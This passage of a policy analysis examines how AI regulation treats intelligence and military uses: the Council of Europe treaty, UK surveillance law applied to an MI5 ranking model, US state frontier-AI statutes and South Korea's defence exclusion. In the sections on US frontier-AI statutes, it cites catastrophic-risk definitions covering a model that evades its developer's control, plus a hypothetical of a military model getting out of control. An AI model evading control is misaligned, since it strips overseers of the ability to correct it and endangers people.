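The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. As of 23 October 2026, the treaty still needed four more ratifications. After the fifth, three months must pass, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, and its exemptions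 have not yet taken effect.

Switzerland may be among the next to ratify. It is outside the AI Act, and its government is building its AI policy on the treaty. *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln*, by Inside IT (2026), reports plans for a survey of where Swiss authorities use AI and what risks this creates. The government could include its intelligence service in the survey, but under Article 3(2) it would not have to apply the treaty to that service.

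Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have declared how they will deal with private companies. The other signatories can wait until they ratify, and any party can change its declaration later. It is therefore not yet known whether Britain, the United States, Japan and Israel would apply the treaty's obligations to their companies.

### What the EU's ratification covers

In its declaration, the EU undertakes to use the AI Act, and possibly other EU laws, to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies that supply or use AI in the EU. The Act does not cover a contractor that works exclusively for an intelligence service, so it does not impose the treaty's obligations on that contractor. The exemptions in the Act and the treaty are therefore consistent in this case, as the Commission intended.

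The Act will protect people better than the treaty's minimum where purposes are mixed, as with the anti-terrorism police. Article 22 of the treaty lets parties grant wider protection. Under Article 27(2), EU countries that are parties also apply EU rules to one another where those rules and the treaty overlap, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty will therefore probably change little for police or companies inside the EU.

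The Article 3(2) exemption has even less effect on the intelligence services of EU countries. When the EU concludes a treaty, its member states are also bound, but only in areas where the EU has powers, and national security is mainly their own responsibility. France, for example, has not signed the treaty itself, so its intelligence service would remain outside it even without Article 3(2). The service would therefore not be subject to the understanding about democratic institutions, but the ECHR and French law would still apply.

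Two gaps may cause more trouble. The first is that the declaration refers to companies that supply or use AI "in the European Union", so it does not seem to cover a European firm that builds surveillance software only for export. Unless the national security exemption applied, Article 3(1)(b) would still require the EU to address the risks from such a firm, but the AI Act would be of little help.

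The other gap is that the treaty could enter into force before the Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027. The EU would then owe the other parties measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI before much of the law it had named for this purpose applied. It would have to rely on data protection law and the parts of the Act already in force, including the bans in Article 5.

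## British intelligence agencies: what governs an exempted use

Governments usually answer critics of these exemptions by pointing to other law that still applies. The Framework Convention, for example, leaves exempt security work to human rights law. Britain is a good test of that answer because no AI law binds its intelligence agencies, but a very detailed surveillance law does. Britain has no general AI statute, is outside the EU, and has signed but not ratified the Convention, which would not oblige it to cover the agencies anyway. The agencies are MI5, which deals with threats inside the country; MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

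### What Privacy International could document

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, examines how intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates that use. The group had to piece together its account from leaked documents, procurement requests, policy papers and public statements.

In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their services used AI for work ranging from summarising to finding key information "in a sea of data", and that they were training it to look for weaknesses in their own operations. Privacy International reports that the British government gave an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with both civilian and security uses. It also cites a 2021 Financial Times report that Amazon Web Services would host the British agencies' data. This evidence shows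 that the agencies use AI and have the computing power for it, but not whom they use it on.

Privacy International's more alarming findings are inferences. It thinks the agencies' AI can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and pick out intelligence targets. In a summary of the full study, it acknowledges relying on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what AI tools can do. It concludes that British agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", and suspects the same of most other agencies. Although the British agencies' practice is secret, the law governing them is public, so anyone can check the claim about their guardrails.

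The agencies' own publications and the research they have commissioned make the general picture plausible. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ described how AI could map trafficking networks and detect disinformation. A study GCHQ commissioned from the defence think tank RUSI found that AI can spot connections across large, disparate datasets that human operators would miss. By 2023 the agencies were lobbying for looser safeguards on large sets of personal data because they felt the existing ones limited their ability to train models, according to Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, which cites The Guardian.

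GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, also paid for CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, spent seven months studying how officials should present intelligence derived from machine learning or language models to senior decision-makers while keeping it rigorous and reliable. The agencies evidently think AI-derived findings need different handling from other intelligence.

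Much less is known about the companies involved. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that British agencies use the same big technology providers as Israel's defence ministry, which had stored vast amounts of data on Palestinians with them and used AI on it. Outsiders don't know how those providers process the British data. The public may care more about this than about the AI itself. In research reported by Computer Weekly, people supported the agencies' use of personal data for operations but opposed sharing it with commercial organisations.

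### The law that applies

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception, hacking and the other main ways the agencies obtain data. It also covers bulk personal datasets, which matter most for AI. The UK government's statutory code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets low or no reasonable expectation of privacy*, defines such a dataset as a set of personal data about many people, most of whom are not of interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. A list of everyone who flew into the country last year would be an example.

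An agency normally needs a warrant to keep and examine such a dataset. A minister must decide that this is necessary, for instance for national security, and proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision. The warrant also lists the operational purposes for which staff may select data to examine, and each selection must also be necessary and proportionate. If the dataset includes health records, the minister must find the case for keeping it exceptional and compelling.

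Parliament loosened these rules in 2024. Lord Anderson had proposed a lighter regime for less private datasets in the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). Under the new Part 7A, an agency can authorise itself to keep a dataset if people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. A Judicial Commissioner approves either the dataset or a category of datasets, and later datasets in an approved category need no judicial approval. Part 7B covers datasets that an agency searches on somebody else's computers without keeping a copy, and it requires approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner.

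In the consultation on Part 7A, the government's draft code suggested that using data for "building and testing machine learning models" could be relevant to whether people have a low expectation of privacy. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies, replied in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that the use does matter, but might point the other way, depending on the model's purpose. For example, training a model on published photographs to sharpen blurred images has little effect on the people in them, but training one to recognise those people in a crowd affects them much more. On IPCO's reading, a Judicial Commissioner can consider a model's purpose before the agency builds it, though this is a question about privacy, not about whether the model works.

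Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate data protection rules for the three agencies, as GRC Solutions' *Data Protection Act 2018 Part 4* (2025) explains. It requires them to process personal data lawfully and fairly and to keep it accurate, and it restricts significant decisions made purely by machine. But Part 4 also lets an agency set aside most of these duties where national security requires it. A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of that need, unless someone affected persuades a tribunal to quash it.

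The UK government's *National Security Data Protection and Investigatory Powers Framework* describes these rules as "multiple layers of protection", but they leave a gap in how data breaches are handled. An agency must normally report a serious data breach to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, but not if the breach also counts as an error under the Investigatory Powers Act. The agency reports that error to IPCO, which has no power to enforce data protection law. IPCO could see no clear reason for this gap and asked the Home Office to consider closing it.

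### What the Strasbourg court required in 2021

The European Court of Human Rights set the standard for bulk surveillance in two judgments of 25 May 2021, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. Both concerned bulk interception, in which an agency taps cables or other channels carrying many people's communications and searches the traffic. The court accepted that states may do this but required "end-to-end safeguards". It divided the process into four stages and held that the state must assess at each one whether the interception is necessary and proportionate.

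In the first stage, an agency intercepts communications and stores them briefly. A body independent of the government must authorise this in advance, knowing its aim and scope. In the second, computers search the material with selectors, such as email addresses, or with more complex queries. The authorisation must identify at least the categories of selectors. Before using a selector that belongs to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it is needed and have someone check that reason internally. In the third stage, analysts examine what the search found, under rules on how they may select and use it. In the fourth, the agency keeps or shares the results, subject to time limits, rules on deletion and safeguards for sharing. An independent body must supervise the whole process, and another form of independent review must be available afterwards.

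The judges found that Britain's regime failed on three points: ministers authorised interception without independent approval, warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to individuals needed no prior internal authorisation. They also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. Sweden did better on authorisation, because a special court granted permits, but it had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. It also did not require its agency to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and its review of complaints was ineffective.

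The British findings concerned a law from 2000. The 2016 Act had already introduced approval by Judicial Commissioners. They must now also approve in advance any attempt to pick out confidential journalistic material from communications intercepted in bulk.

The judgments apply only partly to AI. They concern interception, so they do not directly cover a dataset that an agency has bought or received from another department, though the right to privacy protects the people in it too. In its rules on searching, the court also assumed that an analyst starts with an address, a name or a query. A model that ranks people serves the same purpose as a selector without anyone first choosing whom to look for. If an authorisation has to include the categories of selectors, there is a good argument that it should also include the kind of model. But even then the agency would only have to disclose the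 model, since the court set no standard for how often a search may pick the wrong people.

### One ranking model, from dataset to warrant

Suppose MI5 lawfully holds travel records of ten million people and is looking for couriers who carry money for a terrorist group. It trains a model on the journeys of known couriers, uses it to score everyone in the dataset, and gives analysts a list of the people with the highest scores.

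| Step | What the law checks | Accuracy, bias and testing |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 keeps the records | Warrant from a minister, approved by a judge; necessity and proportionality | No model exists yet |
| It trains the model | The dataset's warrant and its purposes; data protection duties, unless set aside | No test required before use |
| The model scores everybody | The same warrant and purposes | No limit on errors and no specific duty to check for bias |
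| Analysts open the top records | Necessity and proportionality of each selection; IPCO can audit the records | Analysts need not know the error rate |
| MI5 taps a suspect's phone | A new warrant, with the same two approvals | No rule requires the application to state the error rate |
| Afterwards | IPCO inspections; complaints to a tribunal | A wrong score is not in itself a reportable error |

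The law is strongest at the beginning and near the end of the process, where a judge approves the dataset and then the wiretap. Nobody outside MI5 has to approve the step in between, when the model narrows ten million people to a list. The Act's test for selecting data fits an analyst opening a record, but it is less clear how it applies to a program that has already compared everyone's journeys with a courier's.

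The operational purposes limit the search less than one might expect. IPCO reports that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody has ever applied to modify one. It has discussed with the government whether the list of purposes for bulk interception could be more specific. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test, and it accepts that the agencies may need broad ones to respond to a sudden crisis. Still, a purpose broad enough to be included in almost every warrant is unlikely to prevent the agencies from using a particular model.

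Proportionality depends on the missing error rate. Suppose 100 of the ten million are couriers, and the model flags 90 of them along with one in every 1,000 innocent travellers. Analysts get a list of 90 couriers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 people on it is a courier. If the model wrongly flags one in 100 innocent travellers, the list contains about 100,000 innocent people, and roughly one in 1,100 people on it is a courier. The intrusion is ten times greater for the same benefit. The warrant for the dataset could be identical in both cases, and if MI5 has never measured the error rate, neither the agency nor the judge knows which search they are allowing.

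A ranking can also protect people, because it keeps analysts from reading most travellers' records. Without it, they might have to read many more. But the ranking may be unfair. If the known couriers mostly came from two countries, the model may learn to suspect everybody who travels there, and analysts will then find more couriers among those travellers because they search their records more often.

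The public sector equality duty requires British police and other public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Equality Act 2010 exempts MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from the duty. The Human Rights Act still prohibits them from discriminating, but someone has to discover the discrimination before the Act can be enforced.

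The official error figures are unlikely to show how often the agencies' software is wrong. An error under the Investigatory Powers Act is a failure to comply with a legal requirement, such as searching without authority. An agency may comply with every requirement while using a model that wrongly ranks a student as a courier. IPCO found that none of the errors reported in 2024 was serious, which is good evidence about compliance but little evidence about the software's accuracy.

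The student could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases against the agencies partly in secret and does not require complainants to prove that anyone watched them. The European Court of Human Rights considered it a robust remedy in the Big Brother Watch judgment. But the student would need some reason to suspect surveillance, and would have none if a high score only led an analyst to read a few records.

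### The reply that existing tests cover AI

The overseers apply the tests of necessity and proportionality to AI as they do to any other tool. IPCO says it is talking to public authorities to make sure that their use of AI in surveillance "remains lawful, necessary and proportionate". In a statement of the scope of its interest in AI, IPCO (2025) says it mainly wants to understand how AI may increase the number of people authorities can investigate, and how it may change the intrusion on their privacy or that of bystanders. The statement's definition covers ordinary office software with AI features as well as purpose-built systems, and inspectors now use it to identify relevant cases.

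Having a judge decide case by case has an advantage over fixed technical standards because the acceptable error rate depends on the situation. A list of people that is 99% wrong may be worth checking immediately if one of them is carrying a bomb, but indefensible if the agency is only looking for minor smugglers. A judge can take that into account, and does not need a new statute for each new kind of model.

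But the judge needs the right information, which IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel describes in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The aid lists questions for each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. The questions include how false positives and false negatives would affect people, which biases are unavoidable, and how those biases affect different communities. Others cover who decides how often to retest the model, who checks that it happens, and whether more intrusion during training could mean less in operation. The panel also asks whether one model's results become another's training data without a person looking at them, which could turn a single mistake into many. The aid builds on a framework by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) for judging how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. Muffy Calder also chairs the panel.

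An agency that answered these questions honestly would fill most of the gaps in the table, but agencies are not required to answer them. The panel notes that its aid is not the Act's legal test of proportionality and does not represent IPCO policy, and that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers. A Judicial Commissioner may well ask for an error rate and refuse to approve a warrant without one, but whether any has done so is not public.

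IPCO's resources also limit its oversight. In 2024 authorities obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations, mostly for police access to communications data. IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year, 36 of them of the intelligence agencies and the defence ministry. The government then cut IPCO's budget by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their working days from 90 to 80 a year, which it says did not affect authorisations. The advisory panel has six members, including academics and former spies, according to Computer Weekly. Panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024. Sir Brian Leveson, who signed the 2024 report as Commissioner, said in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* that inspections continued to show robust compliance, but that overseeing AI required more technical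 expertise.

Inspectors also depend on what the government and the agencies show them. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused the Commissioner access to certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner received them only in September 2024, after challenging the decision. In January 2023 the Tribunal found that MI5 had unlawfully kept surveillance data for years because it had failed to review and delete material properly. The Commissioner had learned of the problem when MI5 disclosed it in 2019. Oversight worked in both cases, but slowly, and the second concerned deletion, which is much easier to check than a model's bias. Searches under Part 7B may be even harder to audit. IPCO accepts that keeping a log on another organisation's computers may be technically impossible, or may reveal whom an agency is interested in.

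Privacy International wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially automated decision-making. Its objections extend beyond AI, and *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argued that some of the agencies' powers should not exist in a democracy at all. Someone who accepts those powers can still support a narrower change, such as a duty to test a model before using it on people's data and to give the results to the Judicial Commissioner who approves the warrant. Commissioners already read secret applications, so this would reveal nothing to an adversary. Lord Anderson, who is far more sympathetic to the agencies, expects technology, including AI, to require replacing the whole Act for the 2030s.

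IPCO could find out more without a new law. In 2024 it visited every undercover police unit in the country and used a special questionnaire to examine how they authorised and managed their officers. It could examine the agencies' models in the same way and publish whatever it safely can. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has already done something similar. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is an unclassified summary of a review of how that country's two agencies use AI or plan to.

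## Frontier-AI statutes in American states and South Korea

Frontier-AI statutes apply to the companies that train models, whereas the British rules cover the data that an intelligence agency holds. Three American states have passed such statutes. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three excludes military or intelligence AI by name, unlike South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law with special duties for very large models.

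The American laws accommodate the federal government in other ways. The table compares the enacted texts of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a government body be a developer? | Not stated | No | No |
| Risks from lawful federal activity | Not "catastrophic" | Not "catastrophic" | Not "catastrophic" |
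| Conflict with a federal contract | Contract prevails | No such clause | No such clause |
| Redactions for national security | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but auditors see the full text |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If a company reports under a recognised federal rule instead | No copy to the state required | Copy to the state required | No copy to the state required |

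### Who counts as a developer

California law defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 does not define "person", so it is unclear whether a government body that trained such a model would be a developer. American courts usually presume that the word excludes the government unless the legislature indicates otherwise. The revenue test also suits a company much better than a publicly funded laboratory. A public body is therefore unlikely to have the main duties, even if a court counted it as a person.

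The New York and Illinois statutes clearly exclude government bodies, because they define a person as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A Pentagon laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not be a developer under either statute, and neither would the New York State Police. New York also exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium that the state helps to fund. That exemption frees a project the state supports from rules it wrote for companies, and it has nothing to do with secrecy.

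A private contractor counts as a "person" under all three states' statutes. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a frontier model, the company is still the developer. A company that built such a model only for the armed forces might be exempt from the EU's AI Act, but it would have duties in California.

### Lawful federal activity

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

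- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exemption came late in the negotiations over SB 53. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then copied it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions as virtually identical, including on this point.

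The exemption makes no difference in many military cases, because killing an enemy soldier in a lawful war is not murder and an operation that officers direct has human oversight. It matters most for weapons of mass destruction, because the item on those weapons applies even when humans oversee the model. If a US weapons laboratory used a commercial model to help design a warhead for the country's lawful nuclear arsenal, the model would be giving expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon. Without the exemption, the company that supplied the model might have had to treat its own government's arsenal as a catastrophic risk and publish a summary of its assessment.

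The exemption is narrower than a general exclusion for national security. It covers only the federal government, so it does not apply when a state police force or an allied army uses a model. The activity must also be lawful, although a state attorney general could rely on that condition only by persuading a court that the federal government had broken the law. And the risk must come from the activity itself, so a military contractor would still have to assess the risk that foreign spies could steal its model and use it to make a biological weapon.

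The exemption is harder to apply when a model escapes control while an agency is using it lawfully. The developer could call this a risk from lawful federal activity. The attorney general could answer that the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, which might be the same for any customer. No court has decided the point, but the second reading seems better because the first would let a developer ignore a known defect once the army became its customer.

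The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report, and two of them do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, if this results in death or injury. The other is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If the army tested a frontier model on a vehicle and the model got out of control and injured a soldier, California's law, as worded, would require the developer to report this to the state even though the test was lawful. But the developer's 15 days to report start only when it discovers the incident, and the army may not tell it what happened on a classified network.

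### When a federal contract prevails

Section 5(d) of SB 53 also protects the federal government by making the law inapplicable "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Neither New York nor Illinois copied this provision.

If a company retrains its public model on secret intelligence reports and delivers the new version to the CIA, SB 53 requires it to publish a report on that version by the time of delivery. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and a summary of the company's risk assessments. The requirement applies because SB 53 counts giving a customer a substantially modified model to use as deployment, with no exception for government customers. Giving the CIA a model mainly for evaluation would not count.

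If the contract forbids the company to reveal that this version exists, the contract overrides the reporting duty and the company publishes nothing about it. The company would still have to assess the version as its own safety plan requires, because it can do that without telling the public. If the contract has no secrecy clause, the reporting duty remains and the company can only redact what it publishes.

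The word "strictly" limits SB 53's clause to real contradictions, but the company and the agency decide what the contract contains. If both prefer secrecy, they can agree on a broad confidentiality term, and SB 53 does not require them to tell the state. The clause is also not limited to national security, so a contract with the Department of Agriculture could have the same effect.

In New York and Illinois, the company would have to rely on redaction and on federal law. Federal rules on classified information override a state-law duty to publish even if the state law doesn't mention them, so the missing clause probably makes little difference to classified work. It matters more for contracts that are confidential but not classified, because a company cannot avoid New York's law by promising an agency to keep an unclassified product confidential.

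### What companies and states may withhold

All three laws include a disclosure exemption that lets a developer remove from its published documents whatever it must to protect United States national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The developer must state what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.

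No official has to approve a redaction, so a company could remove an embarrassing test result, cite national security and describe the redaction too vaguely for readers to detect the misuse. The five-year rule preserves the unredacted version, which an attorney general who suspects this could ask for in court. But the public version may not give the attorney general any reason for suspicion.

Illinois has a partial remedy, which requires large developers from 2028 to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor the unredacted documents. To protect national security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the auditor's report with redactions, so the auditor may see more than the officials who enforce the law. Even the auditor would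 probably not see classified material, because only the federal government can grant the necessary clearance.

The incident reports that companies file with the states are exempt from public records laws, as are their regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models. Each state will publish an annual overview of incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois overview must not include information that would compromise national security, and the California and New York laws have the same rule. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" national security before they pass an incident report to another part of government, while officials in New York may choose whether to consider it.

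Each law lets state officials recognise a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent, after which a company can follow that rule instead. This would clearly help with incidents on classified systems, because the reports would go to people with permission to read them. New York still requires a copy for the state, but in California and Illinois the federal government could be the only recipient of a report about a model it was using itself.

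Employees are another possible source of information. California and Illinois protect staff who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority that such a risk endangers the public. The term "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so this protection would not cover an engineer who warned about a lawful military use. The engineer could still be protected for reporting that the company had broken the frontier-AI law, and the states' general whistleblower laws also apply. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

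### Why the American laws have no military exclusion

The EU AI Act gives duties to whoever uses a high-risk system, including public authorities, so its legislators needed an exclusion. SB 53 regulates the developers of models, not the businesses that use AI tools (MultiState, 2025). An army that only uses a model has no duties under such a law, so it needed no exemption.

States could not have regulated the Pentagon in any case, because the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 that the Constitution prevents states from controlling the federal government's operations. A state can usually apply its general laws to federal contractors if those laws do not single contractors out or in effect direct the government's own work. The three statutes fit within these limits. They regulate companies, and their special provisions address cases where a company's duties could interfere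 with federal work.

New York and Illinois also left out their own agencies, although the Constitution did not prevent them from regulating those agencies. The omission matters little for now, because a state agency is unlikely to spend what a frontier model costs. It would matter more if training became much cheaper, or if a state decided to build a model for its police.

The American approach has an advantage over an exclusion by purpose for commercial models that militaries buy. A company that sells the same model to banks and the air force must manage the model's risks for both customers, and nobody has to decide what counts as national security before those duties begin. The approach fails when a government trains the model itself, because there may then be no company to regulate.

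Only Congress could give federal agencies such duties, and it could also have inspectors with security clearances check classified models. Members of Congress proposed three frontier-AI laws in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none had become law by early December. Whether a federal statute covered government laboratories would depend first on how it defined a developer. If Congress borrowed the definition of a person from New York or Illinois, the statute would give a federal laboratory no more duties than state law does.

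### South Korea's exclusion

Unlike an American state legislature, South Korea's parliament could regulate the whole government, and it largely did. The AI Basic Act, sometimes translated as the "Framework Act", took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the Act's definition of AI developers includes national institutions as well as companies. A public body can therefore be a developer under Korean law, but not under the New York and Illinois statutes.

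The Act also covers police work. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law as passed, lists "high-impact" uses that include analyzing faces, fingerprints and other biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests, and making government decisions that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service.

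The Act reaches far enough into government to have covered the armed forces too, so the legislators excluded them. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* says Article 4 excludes AI that is "developed and used exclusively" for national defence or security and is designated by presidential decree. "Security" can hardly include ordinary policing, because the Act lists criminal investigations among its high-impact uses.

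The executive therefore controls the designation. The president issues such a decree after a cabinet discussion, without needing approval from the National Assembly, a court or an independent regulator, so the government decides how far its own exclusion extends. It must do so in a legal instrument, however, whereas under the EU's AI Act an agency or its supplier can treat a system as excluded and wait for somebody to object. The arrangement also means that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists as responsible for the Korean Act, does not have to judge which of the army's systems are really military.

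On Chambers' wording, the exclusion covers only systems developed exclusively for defence. A face-matching system that a company built for airports and later sold to the army would therefore remain within the Act, even if the army were its only user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the exclusion more loosely, as covering AI used solely for national defence and security, which would exempt the army's copy. The difference would matter little to the army itself, because the Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and an army that only uses a purchased system does neither.

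This focus on business also makes it less certain that government developers have duties in practice. Chambers describes AI development businesses as those that develop and provide AI systems. A ministry that built a chatbot for the public would fit that description quite well, but one that trained a model only for its own staff could argue that it was not providing anything.

### Korea's duties for very large models

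Article 32 of the Korean Act comes closest to the American statutes. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, operators of AI systems whose cumulative computing power exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. Jeon's *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (2025) reported that the draft decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the three American laws.

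The Korean exclusion can remove this duty entirely, while the American exemption removes only part of it. If a company trains a model above the threshold for the Korean defence ministry alone, and the decree designates this kind of AI, the Act does not apply to the model. Article 32 then does not require anybody to assess whether the model could escape control or help to make a biological weapon. A Californian company doing the same work for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer and would have to assess those risks unless they came from lawful federal activity, though it might not be allowed to publish the results.

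If the Korean company instead adapted its commercial model for the ministry, the original would stay within Article 32, because the company did not develop it exclusively for defence. It is less clear whether the article would cover the adapted version, because the company could argue that it developed that version separately, for a purely military purpose. The original model's risks would at least have been assessed once, but any risks that the adaptation added might not be.

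Korean campaigners objected to the exclusion before the Act took effect. A civil-society report from APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, lists it among the law's most disputed features, along with the lack of prohibited uses and the narrow range of high-impact AI. Because the Act prohibits no uses, it has no counterpart to the EU's ban on live identification. The exclusion therefore removes only duties such as risk management and transparency, and limits on military surveillance have to come from other laws.

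### Express exclusions elsewhere

Korea's approach is more typical of national AI laws than California's is. Vietnam's AI law and Brazil's AI bill, for example, exclude AI that serves only national defence, and Vietnam's exclusion also covers security.

One reason is that these countries mostly regulate how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have influence over how AI is used but host no company at the frontier. It found that binding duties mostly fall on those who buy or deploy AI, on platforms, and on firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. Prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A defence ministry uses AI like any other large organisation, so rules about use can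 easily apply to it, and a government that does not want this has to write an exclusion.

In most of these jurisdictions, however, the exclusions remove little protection against catastrophic risk. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated, so exempting military developers makes no difference to evaluation there. They count duties to assess risk separately.

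The question is also less urgent there than in the United States. Schwab and colleagues used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, published estimates put even the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below it. If a government in one of these countries wanted a frontier model for its army, it would probably have to buy or adapt a foreign one. If the supplier was a large American company, California's duties might apply to the original model while the buyer's law excluded the military version.

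## American defence and intelligence uses of AI

State legislatures cannot regulate the Pentagon's use of AI, and Congress has passed few laws that do. Most limits come from the executive branch's own policies, which exempt national security systems from the rules for ordinary government work. In 2026 an AI company insisted on keeping two further limits in its contract with the Defense Department, and the department responded by declaring the company a security risk.

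### The exemption for national security systems

Congress wrote the definition of a national security system for information security rather than AI. It covers information systems that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses for intelligence, codes and code-breaking, or military command, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission and systems the government must always protect as classified. Payroll, logistics and other routine office systems do not count as critical to a mission.

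The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the ordinary rules for federal agencies in two memoranda of April 2025, neither of which applies to AI that is a component of a national security system. M-25-22 covers buying AI, and M-25-21 covers using it. M-25-21 requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and restates the requirement to update an inventory of AI uses every year. Agencies must also test "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety, and assess its effects before using it. An agency that waives one of these safeguards must publish the waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

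If the Department of Veterans Affairs uses a language model to help decide disability claims, it has to test the model, assess its effects on veterans and list it in the inventory. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have none of these duties if it used the same model to choose which intercepted messages an analyst reads.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes from the inventory AI in national security systems and any AI used "within the Intelligence Community", the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA. The inventory therefore leaves out more than the definition requires. Even a CIA chatbot that answers staff questions about annual leave would be excluded. For other uses, OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion.

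FedScoop reported that the civilian agencies' 2024 inventory eventually listed 2,133 uses of AI. The FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition software, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. Because the FBI does both police and intelligence work, a reader could not tell whether it had stopped using the software or had left it out under an exclusion. OMB's newer guidance should make such gaps easier to interpret, because it requires agencies to list a retired use one more time, marked as retired.

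### The 2024 framework and its withdrawal

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set separate rules for the exempted national security uses of AI. It pressed agencies to use more AI but also to develop safeguards. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) provided the details and sorted uses by risk.

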